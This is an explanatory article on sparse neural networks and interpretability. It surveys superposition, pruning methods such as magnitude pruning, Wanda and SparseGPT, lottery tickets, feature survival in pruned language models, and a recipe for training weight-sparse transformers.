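# Training sparse neural networks for interpretability: pruning, training from scratch, and the costs

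## What is a sparse neural network, and why might it be easier to read?

A sparse neural network is one in which most of the connections have a strength of exactly zero. Engineers have long made networks sparse to save storage, computing time and energy. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, now do so because a person may be able to trace the connections if there are few of them. Some researchers delete connections from a network that already works. Others train with few connections from the start, or rework an existing network until few are left. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually lower accuracy or more computing, and researchers still disagree about how much they help people understand networks.

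### Weights, neurons and the parts of a transformer

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which varies with the network's input even though the weights stay fixed after training. A layer's weights form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input, and a zero in the matrix amounts to a missing connection.

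Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, and that list begins the residual stream, a running record at each token position which every later component reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as

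h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. One coordinate of the stream is a channel.

Attention moves information between positions. For every token, each attention head computes a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, and copies more of the value from positions whose keys match better. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Its neurons read from the channels, apply the nonlinear function and write back to them.

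### What can be sparse

Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are exactly zero. At 90% sparsity, one weight in ten is nonzero. The number of nonzero weights is called L0.

Activation sparsity is the share of neurons or channels that are zero on a given input. It differs from weight sparsity, since a network with no zero weights can still have most of its neurons at zero on a given input. Attention sparsity is the share of token-to-token links that an attention layer switches off on a given input.

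Nearly all the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are nonzero, although people often call these models sparse. Such a model contains many parallel blocks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them, so most of its weights are unused on any one token. Each expert is still an ordinary dense network, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, class these models as weight-dense. The models they trained at OpenAI have as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand.

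Leo Gao, the paper's first author, adds the term "circuit sparsity" in a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. It means that most concepts in a model have no connection to most other concepts. A model with sparse weights automatically has circuit sparsity if each neuron and each channel is treated as a concept. That condition is important, as the arguments below show.

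### Circuits, and two meanings of "pruning"

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that is enough to reproduce one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, when the rest of the model is switched off. Researchers draw a circuit as a graph of nodes joined by edges, and they choose how much of the model each node represents. In some studies, a node is a whole attention head or MLP layer. Gao and colleagues define a node as a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point at which a component reads from or writes to a residual channel, and an edge as one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one residual channel therefore makes three nodes and two edges.

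In this literature, "switching off" a node usually means mean ablation, which fixes the node at its average activation over a large body of data. The rest of the network still receives the node's typical value, but that value no longer carries any information about the current input. Circuit extraction means finding the smallest set of nodes that can still perform the task to a set standard when every other node is fixed at its mean.

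The literature uses "pruning" for two operations. The older one is permanently removing weights from a network. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) do this, then retrain the remaining weights and study the result as a new network. The other is searching for a circuit without changing the model. Gao and colleagues use "prune" this way, and the survey by Barez and colleagues lists circuit-finding methods with names such as Edge Pruning. It is clearer to keep "pruning" for permanent removal and call the search "circuit extraction".

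### Why dense networks are hard to read

If every neuron stood for one concept, a person could label the neurons and follow the weights between them, but many neurons respond to more than one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and a strong weight leading out of it could relate to either one.

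The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studies how this can work in a small network that compresses a list of concept strengths x into a shorter list h = Wx and then estimates the original list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The smallest case has two concepts, A and B, and one neuron. A has a weight of +1, B has a weight of −1, and b is zero, so the neuron's value is A − B. The network recovers A as ReLU(A − B) and B as ReLU(B − A).

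| Input | Neuron | Recovered A | Recovered B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single neuron can represent two concepts, and it fails only when both appear together. If each appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear in one input in 10,000. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes the general point that, for concepts of probability p, the benefit of representing one more concept grows with p while the harm from collisions grows with p², so rare concepts can share neurons with little harm. Concepts that exclude each other, such as two different word sequences at the same position, never collide.

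Weights are harder to read when concepts share space. Multiplying out the toy network's weights gives a connection of −1 from A to the recovered B, although A has nothing to do with B. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies connections of this kind, which exist only because of the sharing. They affect the output but serve no purpose in the computation.

Interference weights also occur outside toy settings. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, examines a one-layer transformer that passes a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens through a stream of 256 channels. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Ignoring small weights would not get rid of such cases, because helpful and harmful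 connections both occur at every size. Finding and removing interference weights in dense models is now its own line of research.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Bereska and Gavves mention another possible cause, noise during training that spreads one concept over several neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives some direct support for the related idea that a dense layer can act as a compressed copy of a wider sparse one. In that paper, a dense layer of 1,024 neurons learned to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. This shows that such compression is possible, but not whether ordinary training forms dense layers in the same way.

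### The argument for sparsity

Suppose a model spreads one concept over fifty channels. Every neuron that uses the concept then needs fifty connections to pick it up. A dense model already has those connections. In a model where each neuron has only a handful, the concept has to sit in one or two channels or most neurons cannot use it. This is the core of Gao and colleagues' argument that having few connections discourages a model from spreading a concept over many channels.

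A neuron in a dense layer with 2,048 channels takes input from all 2,048. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, it takes input from an average of about two. Tracing the connections back through three matrices of that width gives 2,048³ paths, or about 8.6 billion, in the dense model and about eight in the sparse one. In practice, Gao and colleagues avoid leaving any neuron with fewer than four nonzero weights, to reduce the risk that it permanently stops activating, but four connections per neuron still make only 64 paths.

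Sparsity also reduces the benefit of sharing a neuron. In the toy case, the shared neuron has two weights coming in and two going out, four in all. Separate neurons for A and B would each need one weight in and one out, which is also four, so sharing saves a neuron but no weights. If weights are scarce and neurons are plentiful, A and B may as well have separate neurons, which removes the interference.

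Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested something close to this. They trained networks to evaluate a logical formula that is true if all four variables in any one of eight groups are on. A dense network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split each neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and continued training with the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept each group's variables together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

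The random result is more informative because it was obtained without information about which inputs belonged together. Interference falls because two groups collide in a neuron only if it receives all eight of their variables. Once each half-neuron keeps half the inputs, the chance of that is roughly (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so expected collisions fall to about 1/128 of what they were. The experiments are small, and with eight neurons the gains level off beyond about 16 groups, but they show that spreading the same number of weights over more neurons can keep concepts more separate.

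Weight sparsity also helps with interference weights. According to Gao's post, its main advantage is certainty that the interactions between neurons and channels are as few as they appear, because a weight of zero transmits nothing. Methods that extract concepts from a dense model after training don't provide this guarantee.

### The argument against

Frankle and Bau considered three possibilities before running their experiments. Removing weights might not affect interpretability, might improve it by clearing away clutter, or might reduce it. It might reduce it because a large network has room to represent many recognisable concepts separately, and as it loses weights it would have to compress them into forms that are harder to recognise.

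Much of this apparent conflict with the case for sparsity comes from differences in what is held fixed. Kong and colleagues kept the number of nonzero weights constant and added neurons. Pruning an existing network removes weights without adding neurons, so the network has to do the same job with fewer resources. The toy case also favours sparsity because each concept arrives on its own input, whereas a network usually has to build a concept like "cat" from many inputs. When two concepts draw on the same inputs, they can save weights by sharing a neuron, so a shortage of weights encourages sharing. Gao and colleagues still find concepts spread over several nodes in their sparse models, though much less than in dense ones, and they allow that a little superposition may be fundamentally advantageous.

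Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, having few connections per neuron would not make the whole network simple. Engineers can build any digital computer out of two-input logic gates, but nobody can tell what a processor is doing by looking at its gates one by one. A sparse network with millions of neurons could be just as opaque. Gao and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, sparsity would give an accurate diagram of the model's connections, but no one could summarise it.

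### What "easier to interpret" has meant

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, since researchers have used the word "interpretable" for at least four properties.

The oldest measure of interpretability is how selective single neurons are. Frankle and Bau use network dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit is most active with regions that people have labelled, for example as "sky" or "wheel". A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the combined area. This threshold is lenient, and the method doesn't measure how units work together.

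*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) measures modularity from the weights. It splits the graph of each MLP into groups of neurons and measures how much connection strength leaves each group, compared with copies of the network whose weights have been shuffled into different positions. The hope is that a person could study a well-separated group by itself, but neurons grouped by their connections need not share a function.

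Circuit size comes closest to the idea of tracing a decision, but it depends heavily on whether one counts edges, as Gao and colleagues do, or nodes, as Zhang does. In a dense model, a circuit in which ten neurons each read from the same ten channels has 100 edges. Deleting 90% of the weights at random leaves about ten edges, but a reader still has the same twenty nodes to make sense of. Removing weights can therefore lower the edge count without changing how many parts a decision involves.

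The most demanding property is that a person can describe a part in words and the description holds up when tested. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests single weights for this property. A language model is given the passages where deleting a weight changes the transformer's predictions most, and it writes a short rule for when the weight matters. The researchers then delete the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. To pass, the rule must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and its opposite must recover no more than 25%. The rule may also apply to at most half of all positions in the text, which excludes rules like "always". The scoring is repeated on text that the language model has not seen. A rule that passes is a tested description of when the weight matters, but it doesn't fully explain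 what the weight does there.

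## Does pruning a trained network make its parts easier to interpret?

Pruning a trained network mostly doesn't make its parts easier to interpret, at least on the measures researchers have tried. In image networks, pruning leaves single units about as interpretable as before, until it starts to reduce accuracy. Research on pruned language models has mainly examined how much of the original structure survives, and a model can keep its structure without becoming any easier to interpret.

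To prune a network, engineers first train it as usual. They then score every weight, set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, and train the rest until the network's performance recovers. Many repeat these three steps, removing a few more weights each time.

### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude, |w|. A weight close to zero multiplies its input by almost nothing, so removing it should change little. But a small weight on a very large input can still have a large effect. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Wanda that allows for this:

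S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to neuron i. The norm ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over a sample of text. The two scores can rank the weights differently even for a neuron with four inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Input norm | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Magnitude score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
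| Wanda score | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning keeps the first two weights and Wanda keeps the middle two. If the inputs vary independently around zero, the squared error in the neuron's output is the sum of the squared Wanda scores of the removed weights. That is 1.0² + 0.2² = 1.04 for magnitude pruning and 0.09² + 0.2² ≈ 0.048 for Wanda.

In large language models, a few input channels carry values about 100 times larger than the rest. Wanda also compares weights only within a row of the weight matrix, so every neuron loses the same share of its inputs. Comparing weights this way helped in language models, but Sun and colleagues saw no such benefit in image classifiers.

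Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, also adjust the weights that remain. For each layer, their method looks for a mask M of zeros and ones and a new set of weights Ŵ that keep the following error small:

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose two inputs are always equal and have weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Wanda would delete the second weight and lose its contribution, whereas SparseGPT can delete it and raise the first to 0.8, which leaves the output unchanged. An exact solution would take too long for a large model, so SparseGPT works through each matrix column by column and shares the time-consuming calculations between rows. It can prune a model of 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

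Sun and colleagues compared magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT at 50% sparsity without retraining. The dense 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 60.0% on seven tasks. Its average fell to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. The average for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 barely changed with Wanda, going from 67.08% to 67.03%.

These are good results for compression, but 50% sparsity does little to help a person trace connections, because a neuron with 2,048 inputs still has 1,024. The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues are much sparser, with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand.

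### Recovering the lost accuracy

Pruning further usually requires recovery fine-tuning, which comes in two main kinds. One trains the pruned network on the correct labels, as in ordinary training. The other, distillation, trains it to reproduce the original model's outputs. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the label is just "tabby", but the original model might give 80% to "tabby" and 15% to "tiger cat". The pruned network learns to match both probabilities. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) combines pruning with distillation to compress a language model for Polish.

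Whether the pruned network is trained on labels or by distillation affects what a researcher can conclude from it. Training on labels rewards any method that gives the right answer, including one the original model never used. Distillation, which trains the pruned network to match the original's outputs, keeps its behaviour closer to the original's, including its mistakes, but two networks can give the same outputs and still compute them differently.

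A more drastic way to retrain comes from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Their hypothesis is that a dense network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", which could have learned the task alone from its original starting weights. They look for it as follows:

1. Train a dense network from random starting weights.
2. Remove the weights with the smallest trained magnitudes.
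3. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
4. Retrain the surviving weights, and go back to step 2 if more are to go.

Removing 20% of the remaining weights in each round leaves 16.8% of the original weights (0.8⁸) after eight rounds. One-shot pruning, which does all the pruning in a single round, takes less compute but doesn't find tickets as small.

The weights' starting values mattered as much as the choice of connections. Frankle and Carbin pruned a small network for recognising handwritten digits to about 21% of its weights. When trained from its original starting values, the pruned network reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than when trained from new random ones, and it was half a percentage point more accurate. For larger networks, researchers often reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of the very start.

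With this method, the network relearns nearly everything using its smaller set of connections. If pruning encourages units to represent cleaner concepts, the effect should therefore have a good chance of appearing.

### Single units in image networks

Frankle and Bau ran this test in 2019 on ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They trained three copies from different random starts. In each round, they pruned the networks by 20% and reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training. After each round, they used network dissection to count how many of the 2,048 units in the last group of layers matched a labelled concept. Each unit applies one small filter across the whole image.

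The count stayed flat until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually declined. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point and was down one percentage point when 10% of the weights were left. Concepts for whole objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones.

The individual units were less stable than the total. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. A little over half of the original labels were therefore still right.

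This is good evidence that surplus weights were not obscuring clean concepts in the units. It is weaker evidence on whether pruning makes decisions easier to trace, because network dissection ignores connections. With 16.8% of its connections left, the network had as many recognisable units as before. Its decisions could well be easier to trace, but Frankle and Bau did not try to trace them.

In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) later tested more kinds of pruning on a different network, using another measure. They pruned GoogLeNet, also a convolutional network for photographs, by removing single weights anywhere, whole output channels, or the input channels of individual layers. The pruned networks needed about 50 passes through the training data to recover fully. The best one had lost 60% of its parameters and reached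 72.3% accuracy. An unpruned GoogLeNet reached 72.1% with 50 extra passes, so the additional training accounts for most of the apparent benefit of pruning.

The study measured interpretability with the Mechanistic Interpretability Score, an automatic measure of how predictable a unit is. The score tests whether a unit's response to other images can be predicted from their visual similarity to the images that activate it most and least. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, close to zero.

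The measure has a serious weakness, because networks that had not been retrained, some with an accuracy of 0.1%, could still score highly. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that a network that mostly separates colours would have very predictable units but be useless at naming objects. The score was also unexpectedly low in the final layer, where each unit stands for one class and should be easy to predict. Their null result agrees with Frankle and Bau's but adds only modest support.

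### Clusters of neurons

Pruning could also make a network more modular. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for well-separated groups of neurons in the weights. They treated each network as a graph, with neurons as the points and the absolute values of the weights as the strengths of the lines between them. In convolutional networks, the points were channels. An algorithm then divided the graph into 12 groups, X₁ to X₁₂, and they measured the quality of the division with the normalised cut:

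n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i, and vol(X_i) is the total connection strength of all neurons in the group. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the average share of a group's connection strength that goes to neurons outside the group, so a lower n-cut is better.

A few very large weights can be enough to produce a low n-cut, so Filan and colleagues shuffled each trained network's weights within their layers 50 times and measured the n-cut of each shuffled copy. A network passed if its n-cut was lower than those of all 50 copies. The table shows their averages over five training runs each, converted to the share of connection strength that crosses between groups.

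| Network and task | Trained | Shuffled | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, digits, unpruned | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Multilayer perceptron, digits, 90% sparse | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, 90% sparse | 87.2% | 83.6% | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, small photographs, 90% sparse | 67.8% | 30.0% | 0 of 5 |
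| Same, with dropout | 52.8% | 66.5% | 5 of 5 |

In the multilayer perceptrons, the groups are real in the statistical sense, but nearly three-quarters of the connection strength still crosses between them after pruning, so a person could hardly study one group by itself. The unpruned perceptrons also passed the test, and the small convolutional networks ended up less clustered than their shuffled copies. In VGG, a larger convolutional network, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) made a bigger difference than pruning, and the network passed in every run only with both.

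Pruning does seem to remove weights in a pattern that helps clustering in the perceptrons. When Filan and colleagues shuffled only the nonzero weights and left the zeros in place, the copies were more clustered than copies with all their weights shuffled, though less than the trained networks. But pruning had no such effect on perceptrons that could not learn their task because both the images and the labels were random. It did have this effect on networks that memorised a smaller random set, so the clusters depend on learning something and not just on removing weights.

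Filan and colleagues did not show that their clusters had recognisable functions. They also found that rewarding clustering during training, as some brain-inspired methods do, increased it more directly.

### How removing a weight can make a neuron harder to read

When a dense model has spread a concept over several channels, pruning the model after training doesn't automatically gather it into one.

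Suppose a model represents concept A as +1 on two channels, and concept B as +1 on the first channel and −1 on the second. A neuron with a weight of 1 from each channel receives 2 when A is present and 0 when B is present, so it responds only to A. If pruning removes the second weight, the neuron has half as many connections but becomes polysemantic, because it now receives 1 from either concept.

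*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies this effect in small networks that evaluate logical formulas, like those of Kong and colleagues. A matrix C₀ mixes the input variables, and a layer with weights W₁ must then detect groups of four variables that are all on. The product C₁ = W₁C₀ gives the effective connection from each original variable to each neuron. Each entry of C₁ is a sum over many weights, so deleting weights from W₁ changes whole rows of C₁ but doesn't necessarily make any of their entries zero.

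In one run, the dense network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of its trained weights reduced accuracy to 72.5%. Resetting those weights to their starting values raised it to 85.6% before any retraining, because removing the other weights had already produced more of the patterns that detect a group. Retraining then raised it to 96.3%.

The experiments also suggest why some features survive and others don't. Many neurons begin with a pattern close to one that would detect a group of variables. Training strengthens some of these patterns and loses others. The losses are concentrated in neurons where several patterns interfere with one another. In the run above, one neuron would have had to detect four groups after pruning. Retraining moved one of these groups to a different neuron, leaving three.

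As a result, the pruned network could solve the same formula with a different arrangement of neurons, and labels from the dense network would no longer fit. ResNet-50 kept more of its labels than this would suggest, possibly because Frankle and Bau reset the weights to a point after training had begun, when the units may already have started to specialise. Bebchuk and Shavit say that their account covers small networks computing Boolean formulas, and that extending it to larger networks is still a research programme.

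### Features in pruned language models

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a real language model represents. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. They call these entries features, and many correspond to something a person can name.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained separate autoencoders on dense and pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They counted a feature of the dense model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At 30% sparsity, 79.4% of Gemma 2's features survived pruning with Wanda and 21.3% survived magnitude pruning. For Gemma 3, the figures were 66.9% and 52.1%.

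Rare features survived pruning better than common ones. With magnitude pruning at 30% sparsity in Gemma 3, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features rely on weights that many other features share, which makes them easier to damage.

Rare features might also look robust simply because the autoencoders shared a starting point. Two autoencoders trained on the same model, pruned or unpruned, from different random starts had at most 3.9% of their features in common by the same test. The comparisons between dense and pruned models use one random seed as the reference, so some of the matching probably comes from a shared starting point. An autoencoder mainly updates a feature when it is active, so rare features would tend to stay closest to where they started.

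Whether a feature survived pruning also had little relation to its importance. Borobia and colleagues deleted the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The average effects of the two groups never differed by more than 1.2%.

A pruned model can score well on autoencoder measures even when it has stopped working. When Wanda was used to prune Gemma 3 to 50% sparsity, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 64 to 34,020. Yet an existing autoencoder for the dense model left only 2.4% of the variation in the pruned model's activations unexplained, up from 1.1%. At 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more of Gemma 3's features than magnitude pruning did, but perplexity was worse, at 822 against 333. As with the near-random image networks, a good interpretability score means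 little without a check that the network still performs its task.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, asked the more practical question of whether existing autoencoders remain useful after pruning. They show that an upper limit on the additional reconstruction error depends on the expected squared change in a layer's output, the kind of error worked out for the four-weight row above:

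ε² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

ΔW is the change in the weights, and Σ measures how large the inputs are and how they vary together. Magnitude pruning uses none of Σ, Wanda uses only its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses approximately all of it, so the theory predicts that magnitude pruning will do the most damage and SparseGPT the least.

The first half of the prediction held up well. In one test, the researchers delete features linked to a misleading cue, such as gender in a task about professions, and score how well this removes the model's reliance on that cue. Averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the score fell from 0.284 to 0.182 after magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity, to 0.250 with Wanda, and to 0.230 with SparseGPT, the theoretically better method. A general measure of how well the autoencoder preserved the model's predictions fell only from 0.987 to 0.968 under magnitude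 pruning, so relying on it alone would have hidden most of the damage.

The middle layers degraded most, although pruning changed their own outputs least. Gupte and colleagues think these layers inherit errors from earlier ones. Removing fewer weights from the early layers and more from the later ones, at the same reported average sparsity, reduced the Wanda-pruned model's perplexity from 212 to 148.

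*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) studies neurons directly. It links them to influential words in a text and compares their activations before and after pruning to find which associations the model has lost. This method also diagnoses damage from pruning. Neither of the two autoencoder studies retrained its models, so they don't show whether a language model that had recovered from heavy pruning would have more readable features.

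### Similar scores, different behaviour

A sparse network can keep its accuracy and still give a misleading picture of the original. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) showed this with BERT, an early transformer language model. They call their method pruning, but it is closer to circuit extraction. They froze the trained model and searched for subsets of attention heads that could reproduce its answers when the other heads' outputs were replaced with their averages (mean ablation).

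BERT's task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Answering yes when the sentences share many words works on most ordinary examples. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", so Bhaskar and colleagues used such pairs to find out how each subnetwork reached its answers.

Twelve runs of the search at 50% sparsity, meaning half the components were removed, produced subnetworks that all came within about 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples. On one type of difficult example, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still got 74% to 76% of ordinary examples right, but nearly all failed on almost every difficult type. An average score hides these differences, just as it can hide uneven damage across classes in pruned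 vision transformers.

Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork. Four of them mostly linked words that occurred in both sentences, so they seem to implement the shortcut. But removing three of the nine from the full model reduced accuracy on the swapped-word examples from 86.7% to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell by only 2.9 points. Removing the shortcut should have had the opposite effect on the swapped-word examples. Other heads had been using the word matches to work out who did what to whom. Studying only the sparsest subnetworks would have revealed the word matching but not how the full model used it.

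## How do you train a transformer with almost all its weights at zero?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI let every weight change at each training step, then set all but the largest back to zero. This allows the model's connections to change as it learns, which is necessary because nobody knows before training which ones it will need.

A neuron can draw two inputs from 2,048 in about 2.1 million ways, and one layer has thousands of neurons. Choosing the connections at random works badly. In *Rigging the Lottery*, Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019) gave ResNet-50 a random fifth of its usual connections and kept them fixed throughout training. The network classified 70.6% of photographs correctly, compared with 76.8% for the dense version and 72.1% for a smaller dense network with about as many weights as the sparse one.

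Training a network from scratch with only the connections that pruning kept also works less well than removing weights gradually during training. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) found this for ResNet-50 and a translation transformer in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, whether they used new random starting weights or the original ones.

### Earlier methods, built to save computing

Several older methods keep a network sparse throughout training and replace some of its connections as they go. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues, 2017) introduced sparse evolutionary training (SET), which starts with random connections. After each pass through the data, SET removes the 30% of weights closest to zero and adds the same number of new connections at random. At the paper's setting for multilayer perceptrons,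 two layers of 1,000 neurons have 40,000 connections between them instead of a million. In one network trained on handwritten digits, the connections gradually concentrated on the centre of the image, where the digits are.

RigL, the method of Evci and colleagues, chooses new connections by their gradients instead of at random. A weight's gradient measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. For the weight from input j to neuron i, it is

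∂L/∂w_ij = δ_i · x_j

where x_j is the input and δ_i is the effect of neuron i's sum on the loss. The weight itself does not appear in the formula, so a missing connection can have a large gradient. Every 100 steps, RigL removes the smallest weights and adds the missing connections with the largest gradients, starting them at zero. It replaces 30% of the connections at first, then fewer and fewer, and stops about three-quarters of the way through training.

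The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy with each method. The pruning results come from Gale and colleagues, who gradually removed weights from a dense network during training.

| Method | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random connections | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Smaller dense network | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| Gradual pruning | 75.6% | 73.9% |
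| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6% | 75.7% |

RigL still has to calculate the gradients of all the missing connections from time to time. *Top-KAST* (Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using two sets of weights. The network computes its output with only the largest weights, set A. Training updates a somewhat larger set, B, which also includes the next largest weights. Weights outside A don't affect the output, but those in B can grow over many steps until they enter A. A penalty shrinks the weights in B, which gives the weights outside B a chance to replace them. Top-KAST performed about as well as RigL for the same amount of computing, and better at 98% and 99% sparsity.

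All three methods, and most current work on them, aim to save memory and computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse language models trained this way can match dense ones with 8 to 10 times less training computation when data is limited. Interpretability only requires the finished model to be sparse, so researchers can use dense calculations during training if that leads to better connections. The OpenAI recipe does this at every step.

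### One training step

Each step of the recipe has four parts:

1. Run the model on a batch of text and calculate the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for every weight, including those at zero.
2. If the root-mean-square size of the gradients is above 1, scale them down to 1. This is gradient clipping.
3. Update every weight with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models.
4. In each matrix, keep the k weights with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero.

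Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. The limit also applies to biases and to the embedding. Leaving out the practical details, AdamW changes each weight as follows:

w ← w − η · ( m / (√v + ε) + λw )

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ sets the strength of a small pull towards zero. The two moments are m, a running average of the weight's gradient, and v, a running average of the squared gradient.

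Suppose a row has four weights and room for two that are nonzero.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| After AdamW | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| After keeping the largest two | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The neuron has swapped its second input for its fourth. If AdamW had updated only the nonzero weights, the neuron would have kept its original two inputs. The real recipe selects the weights to keep from the whole matrix rather than from each row, so some neurons end up with more connections than others.

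The third weight shows a limitation of the method. It grew only to 0.05, too little to survive, so it starts the next step from zero again. To return, a weight has to exceed the smallest surviving weight in a single step. If that requires reaching 0.1 and the weight moves by 0.03 each step, it will never return. Top-KAST would let a weight in set B keep its progress and pass 0.1 on the fourth step, if we ignore its penalty. Gao and colleagues believe their method could explore different sets of connections more efficiently.

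The moments partly make up for this, because the recipe does not reset them when it sets a weight to zero. Gao and colleagues average the gradient with a decay of 0.9 per step. If a weight's gradient has been zero and then stays at g, its average is 0.1g after one step and about 0.65g after ten. A missing connection that would consistently reduce the loss therefore tends to take larger steps until one is large enough for the weight to stay nonzero.

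Keeping both moments for every weight uses as much memory as in a dense model. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues tried keeping them only for the most important weights, but this always made training noticeably worse.

They also set AdamW's ε, normally a tiny number that prevents division by zero, to 0.1. With a tiny ε, AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a weight with a very small but steady gradient can take as large a step as one with a large gradient. A larger ε keeps steps small for weights with small gradients, which probably helps the recipe bring back weights that matter more to the loss.

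### Going from dense to sparse

Training starts with a dense model. The number of nonzero weights, L0, is then annealed, falling linearly to its target by halfway through training. This recipe is closer to gradual pruning than to SET or RigL, which keep the network sparse from the first step. The gradual pruning that Gale and colleagues tested also allows removed weights to return.

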